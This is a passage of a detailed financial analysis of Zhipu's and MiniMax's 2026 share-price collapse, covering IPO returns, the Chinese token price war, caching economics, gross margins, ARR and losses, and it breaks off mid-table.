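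### The companies did not lose $150 billion in cash

By selling new shares, Zhipu raised HK$5.0 billion in its listing and MiniMax received HK$4.6 billion after costs, according to 杨's figures. When investors later trade those shares, the buyer pays the seller rather than the company, so the fall in the share prices took no cash from either company.

Most shareholders could not have cashed out at the highest valuations either, since only about HK$52 billion of Zhipu's HK$1.33 trillion market value was free to trade at the June high. Most of the $11.6 billion Yan lost had likewise existed only as a share price multiplied by his holding.

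Some investors lost money by buying at high prices and later selling for less. Much of that money had gone to the investors who sold them the shares. The $150 billion does not measure these losses, because it includes the fall in value of all the shares that nobody bought near the highs.

If MiniMax or Zhipu needs to raise money, a lower share price means it must issue more new shares, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Suppose MiniMax wants to raise HK$5 billion. At HK$1,330 a share, it would have to issue about 3.8 million shares, or 1.2% of its March share count. At HK$160.70, it would have to issue about 31 million, or 8.8% of its October share count.

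### Buyers at the offer price and at the high

Investors' returns by October depended mostly on when they bought. The next table shows what HK$10,000 invested at different times was worth at the close on 22 October, before trading costs.

| Bought at | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | HK$39,700 | HK$9,700 |
| First day's close | HK$35,000 | HK$4,700 |
| 12 June close | HK$4,200 | HK$4,100 |
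| All-time high | HK$1,500 | HK$1,200 |

Even after the fall, an investor who bought Zhipu at the offer price had nearly quadrupled their money, while one who bought MiniMax at its offer price had lost about 3%. Ordinary investors, as well as the funds that took part in the offer, could have bought Zhipu at about its offer price, because the shares traded near that level at some point on their first day.

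But most buyers of MiniMax shares did worse than a comparison with the offer price suggests. Demand for the offer far exceeded supply, and the price more than doubled on the first day. Someone who received no shares in the offer and bought at that day's close had lost more than half their money by 22 October.

MiniMax's cornerstone investors bought at the offer price and had a chance to sell at a profit. On 9 July, when their lock-up ended, the shares fell as much as 20% but were still about 75% above the offer price that afternoon. Investors who held on until 22 October had lost the entire gain.

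For buyers at the highs to break even, Zhipu's shares would have to rise to about six and a half times their 22 October closing price, and MiniMax's to more than eight times theirs.

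## How did the 2026 token price war unfold?

By October, Chinese developers were selling capable models for about 1 yuan ($0.15) per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens. But prices had not fallen steadily. Zhipu raised its prices early in the year, and DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose spring price cuts set off the price war, charged more for its cheapest model in October than in June. The term "price war" best fits the period that began in late August, when most of the $150 billion had already been lost.

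### The price changes in order

Developers charge separately for input (the text sent to a model) and output (the text it generates). Prices in the table are in yuan per million tokens, and ≈ marks a conversion at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The last column covers only days when commentators linked a reported share move to the price change.

| Date (2026) | Change | Input price | Output price | Shares that day |
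|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Zhipu raises API prices by 83% | – | – | – |
| 24 April | DeepSeek launches V4 Pro | ≈12 | 24 | – |
| 24 April | DeepSeek launches V4 Flash | ≈1 | ≈2 | – |
| 22 May | DeepSeek makes a 75% discount on V4 Pro permanent | 3 | 6 | – |
| 27 May | Xiaomi cuts prices by up to 99%; its MiMo-V2.5-Pro matches V4 Pro | 3 | 6 | – |
| 1 June | MiniMax launches M3 at twice the previous list price | 4.2 | 16.8 | MiniMax −15.7% |
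| 8 June | MiniMax makes a 50% discount on M3 permanent | 2.1 | 8.4 | MiniMax −8% |
| Late July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | ≈1.4 | ≈8.2 | – |
| 17 August | DeepSeek raises V4 Pro prices, with a higher rate at peak hours | ≈4.5 (peak ≈9) | ≈13.5 (peak 27) | – |
| 26 August | Zhipu launches GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.80 | 2.80 | – |
| 10 September | DeepSeek launches V4.1 Flash | 1 (peak 2) | 4 (peak 8) | Zhipu −10.3%, MiniMax −9.0% |
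| 23 September | OpenAI halves its API prices | ≈0.7 (Luna) | – | – |
| 19 October | MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash | 1 | 4 | – |

Developers also charge much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and reads again. The discount matters most for agents. Suppose a coding agent sends the same 100,000 tokens of code with each of 100 requests. Those 10 million input tokens would cost 10 yuan at DeepSeek's ordinary off-peak price in September. If the model reads the code from its cache after the first request, at 0.02 yuan per million tokens, the total is about 0.30 yuan.

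### Zhipu raises prices and DeepSeek cuts them

Zhipu's 83% price increase did not drive customers away. Calls to its API grew 400% in the same quarter, according to *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* (熵野, 2026). By the end of August, Zhipu's average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year, and its customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens. These figures show that many customers would pay more for better models. They don't show that demand for any one model held up when its price doubled, because they cover all of Zhipu's models and a period with several new releases.

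DeepSeek, by contrast, launched V4 on 24 April in two sizes, the large Pro and the smaller Flash, and priced Flash unusually low from the start. Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and the programmer Simon Willison found it cheaper than all the small American models he compared it with. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, cost $0.20 and $1.25.

On 22 May, DeepSeek made permanent a 75% discount on V4 Pro that had been due to expire at the end of the month, as Zhang reported in *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. Customers avoided a fourfold price increase in June, and competitors could no longer wait for the promotion to end. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek cuts flagship AI model prices by 75% as funding round looms* (2026) put the reduced input price at less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5.

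Xiaomi, which is better known for its phones, followed within five days. MiniMax launched M3 the week after that.

### Did MiniMax double its prices?

Sources disagree about M3's pricing. *MiniMax的黑色6月* (青风, 2026) reports that MiniMax doubled its API prices on 1 June, from 2.1 to 4.2 yuan for input and from 8.4 to 16.8 yuan for output. JPMorgan's analysts wrote that MiniMax then halved M3's price on 8 June. Another notice dates a 50% cut to July.

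MiniMax's own price list, *Pay as You Go*, helps to reconcile them. It shows M3 with a crossed-out input price of $0.60, a current price of $0.30 and the label "Permanent 50% off". The current prices for input, output and cached input are the same as those of M2.7, the previous model, except that requests with more than 512,000 input tokens are charged at twice the normal rate.

The discount began at launch, when VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed M3 at $0.30 and $1.20 as a limited-time offer. The reseller APIYI wrote in *MiniMax M3 launch* that the offer would end at midnight on 8 June, Beijing time. So MiniMax doubled the list price, charged half of it for the first week, and then made the half price permanent when the doubled price was about to take effect. Customers who bought tokens directly from MiniMax probably never paid the doubled price.

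Customers who bought MiniMax-M3 through the cloud platform CloudBase paid 4.2 and 16.8 yuan until 6 July, when CloudBase halved both prices, according to its *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* (2026). The July date probably comes from this cut.

Subscribers who complained of a price increase were right, however. MiniMax raised its cheapest monthly plan from 29 to 49 yuan and began counting tokens instead of requests. According to 青风, one heavy user calculated that work a 49-yuan plan used to cover would now cost about 175 yuan. MiniMax apologised that evening for not explaining the changes in advance, and the next day offered existing subscribers more generous limits.

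This sequence weakens one part of JPMorgan's case against MiniMax. JPMorgan argued that a price is better evidence of a model's quality than a benchmark score, because developers can tune a model for benchmarks. It also argued that no developer willingly cuts prices while demand exceeds the supply of computing. In its view, Zhipu and MiniMax had both tested a higher price, and the market had accepted Zhipu's and rejected MiniMax's. But if few customers were ever charged M3's higher price, the market had little chance to reject it. MiniMax still revealed that it did not expect the price to hold, which is a bad sign. It had some reason for doubt, because two days after the launch the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked M3 below several Chinese rivals, including V4 Pro, in coding.

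The 8% fall in MiniMax's shares on 8 June is harder to attribute, because the whole market was falling that day.

### DeepSeek raises its prices

In early July, the price war looked like it might be ending. DeepSeek had announced it would charge more at peak hours, and on 3 July Goldman Sachs called this a turning point, with pricing becoming rational again, as 刘 reported.

The increase took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August, according to the DeepSeek (2026) announcement. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing on weekdays. Off-peak prices are half the peak rate, but they also rose. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Pro output in early September at $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, compared with about $0.87 after the May cut. The peak price was higher than the $3.48 DeepSeek charged at the April launch. V4 Flash output went from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak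 and $1.32 at peak.

American developers, by contrast, were offering lower prices. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. Google offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price for a limited time. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its strongest model, Fable 5, whose price did not change.

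Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply within two days of DeepSeek's price increase, even though the increase should have been good news for both companies. By midday Zhipu was down 16.6% and MiniMax 12.2%, according to 吕 (2026), in *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解*. 吕 gave several reasons, including disappointment with Zhipu's new GLM-5.3 model, nervousness before the half-year results and the growing choice of models. Zhipu's prices were also part of the problem. GLM-5.2 cost more than twice as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did off-peak, even after the increase, and Zhipu kept the same price for GLM-5.3.

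### The autumn Flash models

On 26 August, Zhipu launched GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that it rated above GLM-5.2, at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3. An introductory discount cut that to a twentieth. 东方财富网 reported prices of 0.80 yuan for input and 2.80 yuan for output, which may include the discount. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash the same day, and Tencent and DeepSeek released their own small, fast models over the next two weeks.

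DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gave off-peak prices of 1 yuan for input, 4 yuan for output and 0.02 yuan for cached input. DeepSeek considered the new model better than V4 Pro and planned to send all V4 Pro requests to it from 14 September, at Flash prices. At off-peak rates, V4 Pro customers would have paid about 77% less for input and 70% less for output. According to the computing company Yotta Labs (2026), DeepSeek dropped that plan before it took effect, so the September price cut applied only to the Flash series.

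Zhipu's shares closed 10.3% lower on the day of the launch and MiniMax's 9.0% lower. This is the clearest case of a competitor's price cut hitting both companies, but it explains only part of their September losses. At midday on 10 September, Zhipu was down 7.9% on the day and 29.6% for the month, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek调价引余震 智谱月内跌幅接近30%* (2026), so it had already lost about 24% in September before trading began that morning. MiniMax had lost about 8% by then.

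OpenAI permanently halved its API prices on 23 September, when it launched its GPT-6 series, and this cut may have mattered more in the long run. 东方财富网 put the input price for the new Luna model at $0.10, or about 0.7 yuan, which is below DeepSeek's off-peak price. If Luna's output price also halved from its July level, it would be $0.60, the same as V4.1 Flash's off-peak price. Chinese developers had long attracted foreign customers by charging much less than American developers, but that advantage had largely disappeared at the low end of the market.

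MiniMax responded on 19 October with M3.1 Flash, which costs 1 yuan for input and 4 yuan for output, the same as DeepSeek's off-peak prices and less than half of what MiniMax charged for M3. Cached input costs 0.1 yuan, according to 财经网's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), which carried the company's press material. That is five times DeepSeek's off-peak price, a disadvantage for long agent tasks. The 70% reduction MiniMax advertised refers to the cost of using the model for agent tasks. On 22 October, MiniMax's shares closed below their offer price.

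### Why prices fell

Running the models became cheaper. For each token, most recent Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This reduces the computing each token needs. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, according to DeepSeek (2026). GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion.

V4.1 Flash took this further by using different amounts for reading and writing. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2026) gave 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output, compared with 13 billion for V4 Flash. The new model also needs only a quarter as much fast memory for its cache. DeepSeek said it was "passing the savings on", and the price changes roughly agree:

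| | Active parameters, V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash | Off-peak price, August to September |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 13 billion to 8 billion (−38%) | $0.22 to $0.15 (−32%) |
| Output | 13 billion to 16 billion (+23%) | $0.66 to $0.60 (−9%) |

Active parameters are only a rough guide to cost, but the input price fell approximately in proportion to them. The output price fell even though each output token uses more parameters. Other efficiency gains or competition might explain that.

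A larger supply of Huawei's chips could also have helped DeepSeek make its May price cut. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro AI* (2026) noted that DeepSeek did not say whether this had made the cut possible.

Falling costs allow a developer to lower its prices, and customers who can easily leave force it to. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud all accept requests in OpenAI's format. To switch, a software company can change the address and access key in its code, then test whether the new model is accurate, fast and reliable enough. The testing takes some work, but the company does not have to rebuild its product.

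Many of the models also have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. If DeepSeek charged far more for V4 than it costs to run, a cloud company could offer the same model for less. This limits prices only when the cloud company has spare computing capacity. Zhipu managed to raise its prices while publishing the weights of its best models, probably because computing capacity was scarce. *陷涨价风波、股价下挫，MiniMax怎么了？* (杨锋, 2026) attributes MiniMax's attempted price increase to the same shortage.

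Large companies can also afford to sell tokens cheaply because they make money elsewhere. Alibaba and Tencent have cloud businesses, and a customer who comes for a cheap model may stay for storage and computing. MiniMax and Zhipu have no comparable business to pay for discounts. In June, analysts cited in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) said companies were offering discounts to win market share, and that narrowing differences between models contributed to this.

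Subsidies do not fully explain the price cuts, however. Alibaba can afford a subsidy more easily than almost any other developer, yet its Qwen3.7-Max was the most expensive model in JPMorgan's June comparison. DeepSeek, which did the most to push prices down, has no cloud or phone business to fund a subsidy.

China's Price Law bans selling below cost to drive out competitors, but a low price alone does not show that a company is doing this. According to 青风, MiniMax's gross margin on sales to business customers was about 70% in 2025, meaning that about 70% of that revenue was left after direct costs such as computing. MiniMax could therefore cut those prices a long way before they reached direct cost, even without more efficient models.

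### How well does "price war" describe the year?

A single average price makes models easier to compare. JPMorgan calculated one by assuming that customers send ten input tokens for every output token and that 80% of the input comes from the cache. For M3, this gives 1.45 yuan per million tokens, the average of eight cached tokens at 0.42 yuan per million, two ordinary input tokens at 2.1 and one output token at 8.4. The June figures below are JPMorgan's, and the later ones apply the same formula to the published prices.

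| Model | June | Late August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 7.20 | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 5.45 | – | – |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.45 | – | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | – | – | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.11 | 2.15 (peak 4.31) | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.38 | 0.72 (peak 1.44) | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | – | 0.56 (peak 1.12) |

DeepSeek's Flash series became more expensive during the price war, because the September cut reversed only part of the August increase. In September, DeepSeek's cheapest model cost 22% less than in August but 48% more than in June, and customers who used it during office hours paid about three times the June price.

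Comparing models of similar ability gives a different result. DeepSeek said V4.1 Flash was better than V4 Pro, and it cost half of what V4 Pro had cost in June off-peak and about the same at peak hours. A customer satisfied with June's quality could therefore pay much less by October if the work could wait until the evening.

The term "price war" fits the small Flash models well but the most capable models badly. In under two months, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all launched Flash models at similar prices, and MiniMax matched DeepSeek's to the yuan. Among the most capable models, Zhipu doubled its prices, DeepSeek more than doubled the price of V4 Pro, and Zhipu kept GLM-5.3 at the price of its predecessor. In June, JPMorgan had expected prices to fall fastest for routine writing and simple coding help, and to hold up for complex work in which mistakes are expensive.

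Zhipu and MiniMax customers are moving work from flagship models to cheaper ones, so each company can earn less per token even if it keeps its top price unchanged. A task that needed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in June could run on the company's GLM-5.3-Flash by the end of August at a tenth of the flagship price.

The timing also limits how much of the shares' fall these price changes can explain. The Flash launches came after most of the fall, and the steep drop on 17 July followed the release of a new model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, rather than a price cut. For MiniMax, the trouble over M3 in June came early enough to have contributed. But Zhipu's shares reached their high a month after DeepSeek's 75% cut, when investors already knew about the cheaper competitor.

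## What do cheaper tokens do to revenue and margins?

In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold and MiniMax's nearly fourfold, mostly because customers bought far more tokens. Falling prices had not yet hurt either company's sales. But each company kept only about a fifth to a quarter of its revenue after direct costs, which leaves little room for price cuts. The accounts end on 30 June, so they don't cover the Flash models released in the autumn.

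### From software projects and apps to tokens

The figures below come from Zhipu's and MiniMax's reports, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB953.9 million ($142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Share from the open platform and API | 86.5% | 63.4% |
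| The same share a year earlier | 15.2% | 30.3% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 50.0% | 12.1% |

Zhipu's API revenue rose from RMB29 million to RMB825 million in a year. Revenue from its original on-premises business fell 20.5% to RMB129 million. Zhipu attributes the decline to being more selective about projects, and adds that some customers moved to its API.

Revenue from MiniMax's original business, its apps, doubled to $42.6 million. Revenue from its Open Platform and other business services rose eightfold to $73.9 million, which accounts for three quarters of the company's growth. Reuters linked the jump to demand for cheaper Chinese models. Business services made up 63.4% of revenue, but this category includes individuals who pay for the Token Plan, a subscription with a token allowance, so the share from companies was somewhat lower.

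This shift made both companies much more sensitive to token prices. If Zhipu's API prices had been 10% lower throughout the first half, with the same usage and costs, its revenue would have been about 9% lower and its gross profit a third lower. A year earlier, the same price cut would have reduced its gross profit by only 3%. A 10% price cut across MiniMax's business services would have reduced its first-half gross profit by slightly more than a third.

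### When customers move to a cheaper model

A customer who buys 100 million tokens a month at 10 yuan per million pays 1,000 yuan. If the developer launches a smaller model at a tenth of the price and the customer moves half of the work to it, the bill falls to 550 yuan, with 500 yuan for the old model and 50 yuan for the new one. The average price per token falls by 45%, and the customer would have to use 82% more tokens, in the same mix, for the developer to earn 1,000 yuan again.

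The required growth rises steeply as more of the work moves:

| Share of tokens moved to a model at a tenth of the price | Change in average price | Extra volume needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −22.5% | 29% |
| 50% | −45% | 82% |
| 75% | −67.5% | 208% |
| 90% | −81% | 426% |

Some of the extra volume may come automatically, because smaller models often need more tokens to finish a task. Zhipu's filing cites estimates from Artificial Analysis that a typical task costs about $0.20 on Zhipu's flagship models and $0.045 on GLM-5.3-Flash. The cost per task is therefore 78% lower on Flash, while the price per token is 90% lower. On these figures, a customer who moved half of their tasks to Flash would cut their bill by 39%, rather than the 45% that the token price alone would suggest.

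### Cached tokens bring in very little

Cached input also lowers revenue per token. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices in September, ten million uncached input tokens cost 10 yuan. If nine million of the ten million come from the cache instead, those cost 0.18 yuan and the other million costs 1 yuan, so DeepSeek earns 1.18 yuan instead of 10.

Small changes in the cached share therefore have a large effect on input revenue. With 80% of the input cached, the same ten million tokens would bring in 2.16 yuan. Raising the cached share from 80% to 90% cuts input revenue by 45%, the same amount as moving half of a customer's tokens to a model at a tenth of the price would.

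熵野 points out that an ordinary token brings in 50 times as much revenue as a cached one, yet both count equally as usage. Growth in token counts is therefore a poor guide to revenue growth, though it is a better guide for a business that sells mainly to chat users, whose requests repeat less text.

Only part of the lost revenue is lost profit. Reading from the cache also saves the developer most of the computing, and output still sells at full price. In the example above, half a million output tokens would add 2 yuan, more than the ten million input tokens bring in.

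### Margins depend on a race between costs and prices

Whether a price cut hurts a developer depends on how fast its computing costs fall. Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of 24.6% in the first half, so it spent about 0.75 yuan on direct costs for every yuan of sales. The next table starts from these figures and assumes that the average price falls by 45%, from 1 yuan to 0.55 yuan.

| Fall in cost per token | New cost | Gross margin |
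|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 yuan | −37% |
| 27% | 0.55 yuan | 0% |
| 45% | 0.41 yuan | 25% |
| 60% | 0.30 yuan | 45% |

If costs fall as fast as prices, the margin stays the same, but the developer earns 45% less gross profit on each token and must sell 82% more tokens to make up the difference. If costs fall faster than prices, the developer can cut prices and become more profitable. Moving to a smaller model helps lower costs.

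Zhipu says its computing cost per token has fallen 80% since the start of the year and that it now runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It also says its average API price had roughly doubled by the end of August. If the lower cost and higher price had both applied to the whole business throughout the first half, the API margin would have been above 90%.

Zhipu's actual API margin barely rose. Its full-year and half-year accounts imply a margin of about 22% in the second half of 2025, two or three points below the latest figure. Timing probably explains part of this, because the biggest savings may have come after June. The 80% figure may also describe the newest chips better than the whole fleet, and newer models may need more computing than the ones they replaced.

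Unused capacity could also reduce margins. By the end of June, Zhipu had prepaid RMB1.24 billion, mainly for computing, more than ten times as much as six months earlier. Prepaid machines cost the same whether or not customers use them, so the cost per token rises if demand is lower than expected.

Zhipu's overall gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4% because its business shifted from on-premises work towards the API. In the first half of 2025, on-premises work had a gross margin of 59.1%, while the API business roughly broke even at the gross level. If both margins had stayed the same, the shift would have cut the company's margin to about 8%. The actual margin was higher because the API business's margin improved, even though the on-premises margin fell to 37.9%.

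### MiniMax's margin went up and down

MiniMax's gross margin rose 5.8 percentage points from a year earlier to 17.9%, which the company attributes to more efficient infrastructure. But it was 11.8 points below the 29.7% that *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (王, 2026) gives for the last quarter of 2025. The comparison with that quarter is more relevant to investors who bought in January.

王 names the price war as one of the main reasons for the fall and cites the halving of M3's price. The halving can explain only a little of the fall, because M3 came out in June, the last month of the period, and sold at the same basic API prices as the model before it.

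A change in the profitability of MiniMax's business services probably matters more. These services had a gross margin of about 70% in 2025, according to 青风. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's total gross profit was $20.8 million. Even if the apps only broke even, the gross margin on the $73.9 million of business revenue would be 28%. For that margin to have stayed at 70%, the apps would have had to lose $31 million on sales of $42.6 million, before any research or marketing costs, which seems very unlikely.

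So MiniMax's room to cut prices had probably shrunk by half or more from its 2025 level before the autumn price cuts began. Subscribers who run agents for hours on a fixed fee and the spring shortage of computing power may both have contributed. The accounts do not break down gross profit by business, so the causes are hard to separate.

MiniMax also has limited control over its costs. Its *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) shows that it bought $75.6 million of cloud services from Alibaba in the first half of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. In August, the companies agreed to raise the 2026 limit on these purchases from $115 million to $300 million, subject to shareholders' approval. MiniMax pays Alibaba's standard rates and uses the services both for training and for answering customers' requests. Alibaba is also a MiniMax shareholder and, with its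 Qwen models, a competitor.

Alibaba's businesses bought only about $0.5 million of API services from MiniMax in the first half, so there is little sign of the circular flow of money that investors may worry about when a supplier owns part of its customer.

Both companies have much lower margins than the leading American developers. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, according to 王. 王 argues that the gap comes mainly from customers, because American software and financial companies gain a lot from AI and can pay for it, while the manufacturers and wholesalers that dominate the Chinese market gain less and are more sensitive to price. This may be true of sales within China, but it doesn't explain MiniMax's margin well, since the company earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside the mainland and still had a lower margin than Zhipu.

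### Why August looks so much bigger than the first half

Zhipu's ARR was about $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). MiniMax put its ARR at over $800 million, with about 80% from business services, 熵野 reported. Both figures look more consistent with the half-year accounts when converted to monthly revenue.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| ARR in August | about $1.6 billion | over $800 million |
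| Implied revenue for August | about $133 million | over $67 million |
| Average monthly revenue, January to June | $24 million | $19 million |

On these figures, Zhipu took in almost as much in August as in the whole first half. Most of the gap between half-year revenue and ARR comes from fast growth. The half-year figure includes January and February, when sales were still small, while ARR reflects only the latest month.

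36Kr's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026) put Zhipu's ARR at $1 billion in July, 15 times as high as in January. If revenue had grown at a steady monthly rate between those two points, it would have totaled about $136 million from January to June. Zhipu's accounts show $142 million for that period, including $123 million from the API. The July figure is therefore believable, although the accounts can't confirm the further 60% jump in August.

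Part of that jump came from new capacity. A shortage of computing power had forced Zhipu to limit sales of its Coding Plan for about six months, at one point to 500 places a day. The company raised money in July and fully reopened the plan around the start of August, after which its sales grew more than fifteenfold, according to *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026). In June, Zhipu itself could serve only about 10% of GLM-5.2 traffic, and other companies running the open model handled most of the rest.

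李 cautions that Zhipu's ARR target is based on management's view of annualised orders, and that revenue in the accounts may differ. If a customer orders a year of service in August, for example, Zhipu receives the whole order that month but records the revenue over twelve months.

Calling these companies' revenue "recurring" also overstates how reliably it will recur. Zhipu recorded only 10% of its first-half revenue over a period, as is usual for subscriptions, and the other 90% at a point in time. Most of its revenue therefore probably came from customers who paid for what they used and had no obligation to return the next month.

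### Two customers and at least 31% of Zhipu's ARR

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that two customers each account for more than $250 million of Zhipu's ARR, and together for at least 31% of it, 熵野 reported. If one left, ARR would fall by about 16% or more. If one stayed but moved half of its tokens to a model at a tenth of the price, Zhipu would lose more than $110 million of ARR.

This is a big change from 2025, when no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Zhipu's own figures also suggest growing concentration. Daily usage by its ten largest customers had risen 98-fold since the start of the year, more than twice as fast as usage across its platform. The comparison exaggerates the trend somewhat, because the customers whose usage grew fastest are the most likely to be in the top ten now.

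Large customers often pay after using the service. At the end of June, customers owed Zhipu RMB783 million, or 82% of its first-half revenue. Most of the invoices were less than three months old, so the large balance probably reflects fast growth in the spring more than trouble collecting payment.

### Has volume outrun price?

Zhipu has responded to worries about cheap tokens by reporting that by 31 August its customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year, at an average price about 101% higher. Daily active paying users rose by 603% over the same period. So far, Zhipu has not needed extra volume to offset a lower average price.

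But Zhipu's revenue grew much less than those two figures imply. Forty times the volume at twice the price would mean 80 times the revenue. Zhipu's API business had an ARR of about $70 million at the end of 2025, so 80 times that would be $5.6 billion. The August figure was $1.6 billion, or about 23 times the 2025 figure. By this measure, with 40 times the volume, Zhipu's revenue per token fell by roughly 40%.

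The mismatch has several possible causes. The usage figure may include large numbers of cached tokens, and tokens that subscribers use within a fixed fee. It may also include tests. In August, Zhipu put GLM-5.3-Flash on two outside platforms under the codename Ox-Alpha, and users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. If those tokens were free, they added a lot to usage without adding revenue. The two figures may also cover different periods, since ARR covers all of August and the usage figure may describe the end of the month.

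Revenue did grow 23-fold in eight months, which is extraordinary, but all this makes the doubling of Zhipu's average price a poor guide to what the company earns on a typical token. GLM-5.3-Flash had also been on sale for only five days when the period ended, which was too short a time to show how many customers would switch to it from the flagship.

Zhipu's ARR reached $1.8 billion in the first half of September, 李 reported. On 16 September, six days after DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, Zhipu told analysts that it expected $3 billion by the end of the year, up from an earlier target of $2.4 billion. Reaching $3 billion would require growth of about 16% a month, a much slower rate than Zhipu's growth between July and August.

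Some of that growth should come through several large cloud providers, which have agreed to host Zhipu's models and share the revenue, starting in October. Zhipu would receive only part of what each customer pays. But if the cloud provider also covers the cost of computing, Zhipu would keep most of its share as gross profit, and a fall in token prices would reduce its margin less.

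## When could the companies make a profit, and who pays until then?

Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu has promised to make its first profit by a particular year. In the first half of 2026, both spent more than three times their revenue, mostly on developing new models, and shareholders covered most of the gap. In July, MiniMax raised about $2 billion from new shares and bonds, and Zhipu raised more than RMB25 billion ($3.7 billion) from new shares. Together with the cash they already had, that money would last each company between three and four years at the first half's pace, but both will probably spend faster.

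### Accounting losses and operating losses

MiniMax reported a net loss of $1,872 million for 2025, but an adjusted loss of $251 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from the preferred shares that investors held before the listing. MiniMax recorded these shares as a debt, which grew as the company became more valuable. If an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares and a later funding round doubles their value, the company records a debt of $200 million and a loss of $100 million, although it has paid out no cash.

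CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives this as the main reason the 2025 loss quadrupled. MiniMax's success with investors made its accounts look worse. The debt reached $3.6 billion by the end of 2025 and disappeared at the listing.

| | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss | $1,872m | $358m | RMB4,718m | RMB2,072m |
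| Of which: change in value of investors' claims | ≈$1,590m | $31m | RMB937m | RMB22m |
| Of which: share-based pay and listing costs | ≈$30m | $34m | RMB599m | RMB86m |
| Adjusted loss | $251m | $293m | RMB3,182m | RMB1,964m |

The split for MiniMax in 2025 is an estimate from the yuan figures in China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. Share-based pay uses no cash either, but it costs shareholders because employees receive part of the company.

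The adjustment also reverses the trend. MiniMax's net loss fell 11% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, while its adjusted loss more than doubled, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's revenue jumps 280% as business customers drive growth* (2026). Zhipu's net loss fell 12%, while its adjusted loss rose 12%. The Standard's headline, *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026), is accurate, but the net loss narrowed because an accounting charge had nearly disappeared.

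Even the adjusted figure makes Zhipu's business look slightly better than it is, because it includes RMB144 million of profit from companies in which Zhipu owns stakes and RMB50 million of investment gains. Zhipu's operating loss, which excludes both, grew from RMB1,899 million to RMB2,147 million.

### Where the money goes

The next table shows what each company spent for every 1.00 of revenue. It uses MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* and Zhipu's announcement of the same title.

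| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of serving customers | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Research and development | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Selling and administration | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Total | 3.86 | 3.26 |

Staff pay is spread across these lines and makes up only about 15% of the total at each company. MiniMax had 568 employees at the end of June and Zhipu had 981. *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, used the listing documents to show that both companies spend more on computing than on everything else combined.

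Computing also accounts for most of the recent increase in research spending. MiniMax's research spending rose 139% from a year earlier, to $297 million, which the company attributes mainly to cloud services for training. At Zhipu, research spending rose 34% while total staff pay fell slightly.

Without any research spending, Zhipu would have come close to breaking even. Its gross profit of RMB252 million almost covered the RMB281 million it spent on selling and administration. MiniMax's gross profit of $21 million covered little more than a third of its own selling and administrative costs. Neither company can stop training new models, though, because customers can move to a rival's newer model within days.

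### How much revenue would cover the costs?

MiniMax and Zhipu spent similar amounts on research, selling and administration in the first half, each at a rate of roughly $710 million a year. The revenue each needs to cover these costs depends heavily on its gross margin.

| Gross margin | Annual revenue MiniMax needs | Annual revenue Zhipu needs |
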